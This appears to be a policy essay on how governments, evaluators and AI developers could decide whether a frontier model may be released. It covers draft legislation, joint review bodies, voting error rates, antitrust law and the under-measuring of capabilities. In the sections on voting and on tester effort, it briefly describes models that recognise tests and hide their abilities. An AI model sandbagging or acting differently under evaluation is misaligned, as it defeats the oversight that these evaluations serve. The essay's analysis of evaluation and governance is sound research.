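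The requirement that the risk be imminent could be the most serious obstacle. Tests can show that a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, but not that an amateur is about to try. The government could therefore lose when a model is dangerous but nobody has misused it yet, which is the case a release agreement is meant for. A judge might treat the release itself as the imminent event, but the government could not count on that.

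Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, but also wanted a meaningful legal standard to prevent abuse. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. After the Pentagon dispute and the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic would understandably want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department.

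Mowshowitz replied that the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because mistakes about advanced AI, unlike most dangers at work, may be impossible to undo. He pointed out that the workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without giving the employer notice. He added that the government had already acted first with Fable 5, but in a terrible, improvised way, and that a formal procedure with a quick court challenge would be an improvement. Suspending first seems the better approach for hosted models, because a wrongful suspension of a week or two is expensive but the developer can put the model back on sale.

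The Anthropic draft also relies heavily on evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override some state laws, only Congress could then tighten those rules. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators.

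Cimino promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with the clause that stops any other agency from suspending a model. If export controls survive, the government could bypass the court as it did in June, but if they don't, it would lose the only tool it has used to take a model offline.

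Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which gives an early outline of a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started to develop a model or planned to use one internally, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. A federal agency or a government-licensed auditor would check their work. The government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

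This is much closer to the threshold in a release agreement than the draft bill is. Officials would look at what the model can do and how good its safeguards are, and Deutscher's account mentions no need to show that a catastrophe is imminent. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI took a similar position hours later, writing that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. The company, rather than the government, would then have to prove its case. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas.

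Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Such rules could favour established companies, which can afford audits more easily than small ones, though the draft bill's $500 million revenue threshold would presumably exempt small rivals from its heaviest duties. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed Amodei's position on state laws and on companies' liability for harm, but doubted that careful work by developers would be enough to make advanced AI safe.

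Congress may soon take up some version of these ideas. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have called for AI legislation. Stanton expects they may face resistance from the White House (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

### Whether officials could do the work

Governments employ some excellent testers, and the UK institute quickly found holes in the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But finding one hole is a smaller job than deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. METR's study of automated research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, while the June order gives officials up to 30 days. The NSA may be quick at testing models' hacking abilities because it can prepare its tests in advance. Testing for biological risks and loss of control would need different specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire and can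 pay far more.

Organisation is also a problem. In August, the White House had reportedly not put any one department or official in charge of AI oversight, and the National Cyber Director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading it together. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about OpenAI's proposal, warned that most of what such a regime needs does not exist yet, including threshold definitions and institutions to do the assessing.

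A government could leave most of the testing to licensed auditors, as Amodei suggests, and keep only the decision about release. It would need fewer specialists, but still enough to tell a thorough report from a careless one. Without them, officials would either accept whatever the auditor recommended or reject it for reasons they could not defend technically.

### When governments disagree

Agencies within one government can reach different conclusions about the same model. In late June the Pentagon and the NSA still opposed the return of Fable 5 after other agencies had decided it was safe. A release agreement would have to specify which body's finding applies.

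Governments can also disagree with each other, and the consequences depend on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a hosted model can usually block users by location and obey each government in its own territory. But the American order against Fable 5 also took the model away from customers in Britain and the EU, which Mowshowitz thinks permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. With an open-weight model, the most lenient government effectively decides for everyone, because people elsewhere can download the model once it is online.

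Governments that test the same model and share their results would probably disagree less often, so it matters whether the unpublished American framework lets companies show their models to foreign institutes. If it does not, the UK institute might not see a model until it goes on sale, weeks after the NSA saw it.

An agreement with signatories in several countries would also have to settle which government decides. Zhipu AI of China and Mistral AI of France signed the Seoul commitments, and a Chinese company is unlikely to let the director of the NSA decide whether it may release a model. If each company's home government decided, the signatories would again face different thresholds for equally capable models. They could require approval from every government, but each government could then veto releases to protect its own companies.

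## The case for letting the parties decide together

The signatories to a release agreement could set up a joint body to make the decision instead of leaving it to one party. Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes would test each model, argue about the results and reach a single decision on whether it crosses the danger threshold. No such body exists, but companies and governments have tried some of its parts.

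Each party would bring evidence that the others lack, such as the developer's training records, an evaluator's results from other companies' models, and the government's intelligence about attackers. A party deciding alone would have to ask the others for this evidence and might not get it. In the Fable 5 dispute, each side relied on its own sources. A joint body could have tested the jailbreak on harder targets while both sides watched.

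The parties would also check each other's work. METR has already caught a mistake in Anthropic's survey data, and a developer's engineers might notice that an evaluator got a low score because it had set up the model's tools badly.

Developers may also accept a verdict more readily if they helped reach it. In mock trials that the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran in the 1970s, people who controlled how their side was presented thought the procedure was fairer, even when they lost. Those people had little at stake, and a company that stands to lose billions may be harder to satisfy. Still, a developer that helped choose a test can't easily call it unrealistic after its model fails.

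A joint body would be slower than a single decider, and more people would hold dangerous or valuable secrets. Intelligence agencies would probably refuse to brief employees of foreign companies, so a small group with security clearance might have to read some of the evidence on behalf of the others.

### A consortium of developers and evaluators

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a permanent organisation of AI developers and outside evaluators. It would decide which tests matter most, accredit evaluators, assign them the tests and develop standards from the results. It would also help manage companies' safety policies and coordinate developers' responses to alarming results, which is close to what a release agreement would require.

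The proposal responds to a shortage of evaluators and a lack of coordination between them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six organisations that tested for large-scale risks in September 2023, and could name a partner for only two of them. They worried about a race to the bottom, poorly allocated effort and barriers to sharing knowledge. A consortium would reduce the number of agreements needed. Six developers dealing separately with six evaluators need 36 sets of terms, but they would need only 12 if everyone dealt with the consortium. If the consortium assigned evaluators, a developer also couldn't pick a lenient one.

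Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a narrower arrangement, a standards authority modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. FINRA answers to a federal agency, and the three companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

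In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, 李 reports that the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. Its planners had not agreed on whether it should run tests itself or how it would divide work with CAISI. They did not expect Meta and many open-weight developers to be in the first round of assessments, although the authority could cover them later if their models were capable enough.

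This plan would give a release agreement common standards and a list of qualified auditors. But nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have, and its founders would be three of the companies it judges. Critics whom 李 cites fear that it could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers who had no part in writing the standards. Giving evaluators and government institutes seats on the authority would help reduce that risk.

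### Tests that institutes and rivals have shared

The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Each institute used its own hacking challenges. The American tests put the model slightly behind the best comparison model, while the British tests put it ahead on apprentice-level tasks. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but if the threshold had been "better at hacking than any existing model", the two institutes could have reached opposite verdicts.

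A larger group of national institutes then ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. A joint body would therefore have to agree on prompts, tools and the number of attempts as well as the questions. These exercises are good practice for that, but the institutes were comparing methods and informing developers. They did not have to agree on whether anyone could release a model.

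In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other, and they published the results in August. Anthropic looked for misbehaviour in four OpenAI models and found that the reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced wrong answers but made the models less useful.

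Anthropic's praise for o3 is encouraging because it suggests that a company can judge a competitor fairly, though the evidence is limited. All the models were already on sale, so a harsh verdict would have embarrassed the other company but not stopped a release. Each company also used tests it knew well from its own models, which makes direct comparisons unreliable.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, but a release agreement would have to guarantee that testing access by contract.

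### A common scale for jailbreaks

Sharing tests does not help much if the parties can't agree on how bad a result is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors complain that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers.

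In July 2026, after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it had been developing with partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking and scores them on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same help from existing tools | The model produces expert-level work with severe consequences |
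| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skill and many attempts | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

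Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been serious, but it would score CJS-0 today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. At the other end of the scale, a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack scores CJS-4, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

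Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense, but Anthropic made this its main argument in June, and officials disputed it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak would get CJS-0 however easy it was to use. The two sides would still have to settle the facts by testing, as they would with the scale that CNAS proposed. The baseline also rises each time a developer releases a stronger model, so the same jailbreak of another company's model can then get a lower score.

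Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale for rating jailbreaks will struggle to win trust if the companies it applies to also maintain it, and that it should move to a neutral organisation such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The post's author helped to found an OWASP project that is building a competing scale, but the concern is reasonable. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November. The forum's proposal has broader support than one company could offer, but the forum isn't neutral either.

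Resilient Cyber also warns against relying on one number. For years, US government agencies set deadlines for fixing software flaws according to a severity score that did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting the flaw. They have since replaced that approach. Similarly, the same jailbreak is less dangerous in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can control a company's servers. A joint body could use the scale to describe a jailbreak, but it would still need to vote on whether to withhold the model.

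### How many votes should clear a model

Suppose a joint body has five judges who err independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of clearing a dangerous model and the same chance of objecting to a safe one. The body's error rates then depend heavily on how many votes are needed for release.

| Votes needed to clear | Dangerous models released | Safe models withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
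| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If one vote is enough to release a model, the body withholds a dangerous one only when all five judges are right. The chance of that is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so the body releases it 41 per cent of the time. If all five must agree to release a model, the body releases a dangerous one only when all five are wrong, which happens once in 100,000 cases. But a safe model then also needs five correct votes, so the body withholds it 41 per cent of the time.

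As more votes are required for release, the number of safe models withheld for each additional dangerous one rises quickly. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 models, 500 of them dangerous, raising the requirement from three votes to four would withhold about four more dangerous models and 690 more safe ones, or roughly 170 safe models for each dangerous one. Raising it from four votes to five would increase that ratio to about 14,000 to one. A fourth vote seems worth having for an open-weight model, whose release nobody can undo, but unanimity is much harder to justify.

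These figures depend heavily on the judges making independent mistakes. Judges who all use the same elicitation method, or rely on the same data from the developer, will tend to miss the same dangers. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities could fool all the judges.

Suppose each judge still wrongly clears 10 per cent of dangerous models, but 5 per cent of dangerous models have a hidden ability that no judge's tests can detect. Majority rule would then release 5.1 per cent of dangerous models and unanimity 5.0 per cent, so requiring the extra votes would stop very few additional releases. The body would do better to keep majority rule and have its judges test in different ways. That is a good reason to include several kinds of organisation, provided that they don't all use one standard set of tests. The body would also need some common tests to compare models.

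### The unilateralist's curse

Developers now decide separately whether to release their models. If five of them have models of about the same strength, the public gets a dangerous ability as soon as one developer wrongly clears its own. This has much the same effect as letting one vote out of five clear a model, which no joint body would allow. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of making this error, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five developers and 65 per cent with ten.

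The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that person is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. This can happen even when, as in the example, nobody is selfish or reckless.

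Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. Each member could discuss the decision with the others first, allow for the chance of being the most optimistic member, or defer to a group procedure such as a majority vote. A release agreement with a joint body would turn this advice into an obligation. The agreement should not give every member a veto, because the most pessimistic member would then decide for everyone.

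The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a single developer's mistake is then permanent.

### Rivals as judges

Competitors are among the few organisations with the skill and computing power to test a frontier model properly, and they have a strong motive to find its flaws. Amazon, which builds its own models, found the Fable 5 jailbreak within days of release.

The same motive makes it risky to give competitors a vote. Suppose two of the five judges work for rivals and object to every release. Under majority rule, a safe model would need the votes of all three other judges, and the body would withhold 27 per cent of safe models instead of 0.9 per cent. If the two rivals had agreed with the developer to clear each other's models, the body would release 27 per cent of dangerous ones. Even if the developer had just one of the five votes on its own model and always voted to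 clear it, the body would release 5.2 per cent of dangerous models instead of 0.9 per cent.

The body could let competitors test models without giving them a vote. A competitor would submit a jailbreak or a method for drawing out a hidden ability, and a neutral tester would try to reproduce the result. If the tester succeeded, the competitor's motives would not matter. The tester could also run the method itself, so that the competitor never handled an unreleased model or learned its release date.

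Evaluators and government institutes would then hold the votes. Developers would still choose tests, give evidence and comment on draft findings, but they would have less control than equal partners would. This seems an acceptable tradeoff, and it would also help with antitrust law.

### When an agreed pause breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning courts won't consider a justification. These include plain agreements between competitors to limit output.

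An agreement to withhold products can look very much like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal pausing agreement is the riskiest version and could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still force its competitors to stop work.

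The features that make an agreement effective also help prove that it exists. A company will want its rivals to make firm promises, accept inspections and pay penalties if they cheat, and Felstead points out that these are all evidence of an agreement between competitors. Even a company that expects to win in court might not want to risk years of litigation. A successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves the agreement.

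Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by claiming that competition was dangerous.

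The argument for a release agreement is uncomfortably similar, since its supporters fear that competition will push companies into releasing dangerous models. The signatories could reply that they would withhold only models that fail a specific test and compete freely on the rest, whereas the engineers restricted bidding on every job, safe or not. Felstead thinks a court might also be more sympathetic because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. This is plausible, but companies could not rely on it.

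A safety body can also break the law through the conduct of its members, as in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a question about such devices, and the chairman drafted a reply suggesting that ones like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then used the reply against Hydrolevel.

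The Supreme Court held the society liable although it was a nonprofit, had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Its officials had acted with its apparent authority, and the Court wanted to give it a reason to supervise them. A joint AI body would face the same danger on a much larger scale, because a finding against a small developer's only model could put the developer out of business.

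Open membership and majority voting don't remove this danger. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, immunity from antitrust law, partly because people with an economic interest in the result had so much influence over it.

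### Designs that lower the legal risk

The signatories could reduce the risk of a successful lawsuit in several ways:

- Each developer signs a separate contract with the joint body and makes no promises to its rivals.
- Only the developer whose model crosses the threshold has to withhold it, so that one company's failed test doesn't reduce another's output.
- The threshold is technical and public, and the restriction ends when the model meets it. Developers don't discuss prices, customers or release dates.
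- No employee of a developer votes on any model or interprets the threshold, which would prevent a repeat of *Hydrolevel*.
- Any developer can join on the same terms, and the body gives written reasons and allows appeals.

The resulting design resembles a single shared auditor, except that several organisations vote on the decision. It leaves out the third step of coordinated pausing, in which other developers pause work on similar models. This is a modest loss for an agreement about releases, because the body would test those models before they were released anyway.

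Some protection against antitrust claims is already available. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that follows fair procedures and notifies the government has to pay only a plaintiff's actual losses, instead of triple damages. The law does not protect the companies that take part, and it may not cover a binding promise to withhold models. The signatories could also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge their agreement, though a favourable answer would not stop anyone else from suing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests.

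Some people would go further and exempt AI companies from part of the law. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 that would let AI companies share information about threats. That exemption would help a joint body pool evidence, but it is probably too narrow to cover a promise to withhold models. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. This suspicion is understandable, since three of the largest developers want to write the industry's standards.

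Felstead opposes a general exemption too. He would prefer that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the antitrust laws, explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Congress could still let a joint body decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

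## Whether those who gain from a release measure too low

Whoever decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, the developer usually does much of the testing beforehand. A developer that wants to release its model would prefer a low score, and it controls how hard its staff try to get a high score.

### Why stopping early pays

A simple formula shows how this can bias a result without anyone lying. Let C be the model's true capability, meaning the score that a skilled and determined attacker could get out of it. Testers see only a measured score, M. It falls short of C by a gap, g, which shrinks as the testers' effort, e, increases:

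M = C − g(e)

The agreement allows release if M is below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 50 points on a hacking test and the model's true capability is 56, so the developer ought to withhold the model. A basic test gives a score of 24, which is 32 points too low, and each week of work on better prompts and tools halves the gap.

| Weeks of extra work | Gap | Measured score | Release allowed? |
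|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 24 | Yes |
| 1 | 16 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 48 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 52 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 54 | No |

A developer that stops testing after two weeks can truthfully report a score of 48 and release the model. A third week of testing would cost little, but it could not help the developer commercially, because it would delay the release by a week if the score stayed below 50 and prevent it if the score rose above 50.

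Stopping early makes no difference for most models. A model with a true capability of 40 stays below the threshold however long the testers work, and one at 90 scores 58, already above the threshold, before they start. Testers who stop after two weeks wrongly clear only models with a true capability between 50 and 58, and those who stop after four weeks wrongly clear only models between 50 and 52.

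The chance of an outside retest changes a developer's choice between testing thoroughly and stopping early. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion, and a developer loses all of that and pays a penalty if a retest shows that its model is above the threshold. If the model is below the threshold, the developer earns $1 billion either way. If the model is above it, thorough testing earns the developer nothing, while stopping early earns $1 billion unless a retest exposes the model.

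Stopping early therefore pays if the chance of exposure is less than the value of the release divided by the sum of that value and the penalty. With no penalty, it pays unless exposure is certain. With a $1 billion penalty, it pays if the chance is below 50 per cent, and with a $4 billion penalty, below 20 per cent. The retest can expose an early stop only if it is more thorough than the original test, because an outsider who stopped after two weeks would get 48 too.

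Staff can bias results downward without intending to. They will probably look for a mistake in the test if a score is alarmingly high, but may never discover that a broken tool caused a reassuringly low one.

The same reasoning applies to tests of safeguards. In early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR thought that AI companies were implicitly relying on low scores as evidence that their models were safe, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Some developers now rely on safeguards instead, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If they stop looking for jailbreaks too early, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

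### How much a score depends on the tester

The numbers above are invented, but researchers have measured real gaps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

They used three simple techniques: they let each model process many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), had it summarise its earlier work when it ran short of memory, and let it submit up to 999 answers to a task. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. The table compares scores at testers' usual token budgets with scores at the larger ones.

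| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

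The two large gains varied widely between models. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because testers already allow large budgets for them. On HealthBench, more tokens didn't help much.

Letting the models submit more than one answer improved results on all five tests, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points with feedback on whether the answers were right and 9 without it. Hackers usually find out at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to make a pathogen may have to wait days or weeks for a result, so these techniques would probably help them less.

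AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that larger token budgets greatly improve results on hacking tests. About 8 per cent of the tasks in one set were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimates that the best models have an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a skilled human roughly 2 hours when the budget is 2.5 million tokens, and roughly 14 hours when it is 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

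If the danger threshold were a 10-hour hacking task, the same models would be well below it with the small token budget and above it with the large one. A developer could get the lower result without manipulating anything, because AISI itself used a budget of 2.5 million tokens in earlier research.

These findings also complicate the formula. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget increased by the same factor, without levelling off. If scores keep rising with the budget, a model has no single true capability, so the parties to an agreement would have to specify an attacker, for instance one with $10,000 to spend on computing. As computing becomes cheaper, that attacker could do more with a model the parties had already cleared.

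Better tools can matter as much as bigger budgets. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR study in which changing the elicitation affected results on some tasks much more than changing the model version did. It argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration.

McFadyen and colleagues did not further train the models they tested. An attacker could do so with an open-weight model, so the results are a lower bound on what the models can do. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so even a thorough test can understate their capabilities.

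### OpenAI and XBOW test GPT-5

OpenAI and an outside firm formed very different impressions of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI found that the model was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, o3, and slightly worse on one set of exercises. GPT-5 could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity.

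XBOW, which sells automated security testing, then put GPT-5 into its own system, where a central coordinator directs specialised agents with tools designed for AI. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report that the system's success rate on an internal test was 79 per cent with GPT-5 and 55 per cent with a mixture of Claude and Gemini models. With GPT-5, it also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

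The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with the Claude and Gemini mixture. Neither comparison shows how much XBOW's tools added to GPT-5, and XBOW has a commercial reason to credit its tools. De Moor and Ziegler do not dispute OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds. But anyone who read only OpenAI's results would have underestimated what a well-equipped user could do with the model.

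OpenAI had also asked another outside firm, Irregular, to test GPT-5's hacking abilities. Outside evaluators can still underestimate a model if their budget is small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

This shows that developers could get low scores by testing too little, but not that they do so deliberately. The clearest case of under-elicitation by a developer is one Anthropic itself disclosed in 2024. METR's calculation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was also close to the company's own private figure. Different scores don't prove bias either, because the American and British institutes got different results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and neither had a product to sell.

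### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence that financial incentives can corrupt measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it for two years with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, many highly polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

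Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. This happened under rules that seemed strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports.

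The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
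- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants still in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particles in the air, with readings just below the limit at 73 per cent of all plants. The engineers found that 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

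Under the new system, such false readings fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

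The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. The results convinced the regulator to reform the whole system. Software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre the economists belong to.

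### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for a release agreement is that the same audit firms reported differently under different contracts. The signatories don't need to find evaluators of exceptional integrity if they can make accuracy more profitable than leniency. They also shouldn't rely on certification and the threat of losing it, since Gujarat had both while its auditors were making up readings.

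Rechecking is harder to copy in AI testing. The engineers in Gujarat took the same measurements as the auditors, at the same places and with the same technology, so a large and systematic difference meant the auditors had been wrong. AI testers have no such standard test. Repeating a weak test would give the same low score, and a better test could give a higher one even if the first tester had been honest. AI testers do have the advantage of being able to retest exactly the same model, whereas a plant's emissions change from day to day.

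The small number of AI developers also makes low measurements hard to detect. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 audit readings, enough to see a suspicious cluster just below the limit. A handful of companies releasing a few models a year would not produce a clear pattern for a long time, even if all of them were stopping their tests early.

Random assignment also works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can test frontier models, and they specialise in different risks. Evaluators need time to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning or rotating auditors for more than a year at a time.

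Paying evaluators from a central pool might change less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because METR and Transluce already refuse fees for their embedded work. They still depend on developers for access, so pooling fees while letting each developer decide what its evaluator can see would leave much of the conflict of interest in place.

### Reasons to overstate danger

Developers can also gain by making a model sound dangerous, because an alarming announcement advertises the model's power. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, accused Anthropic of doing this with Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The suspicion is still reasonable, and outsiders have checked it.

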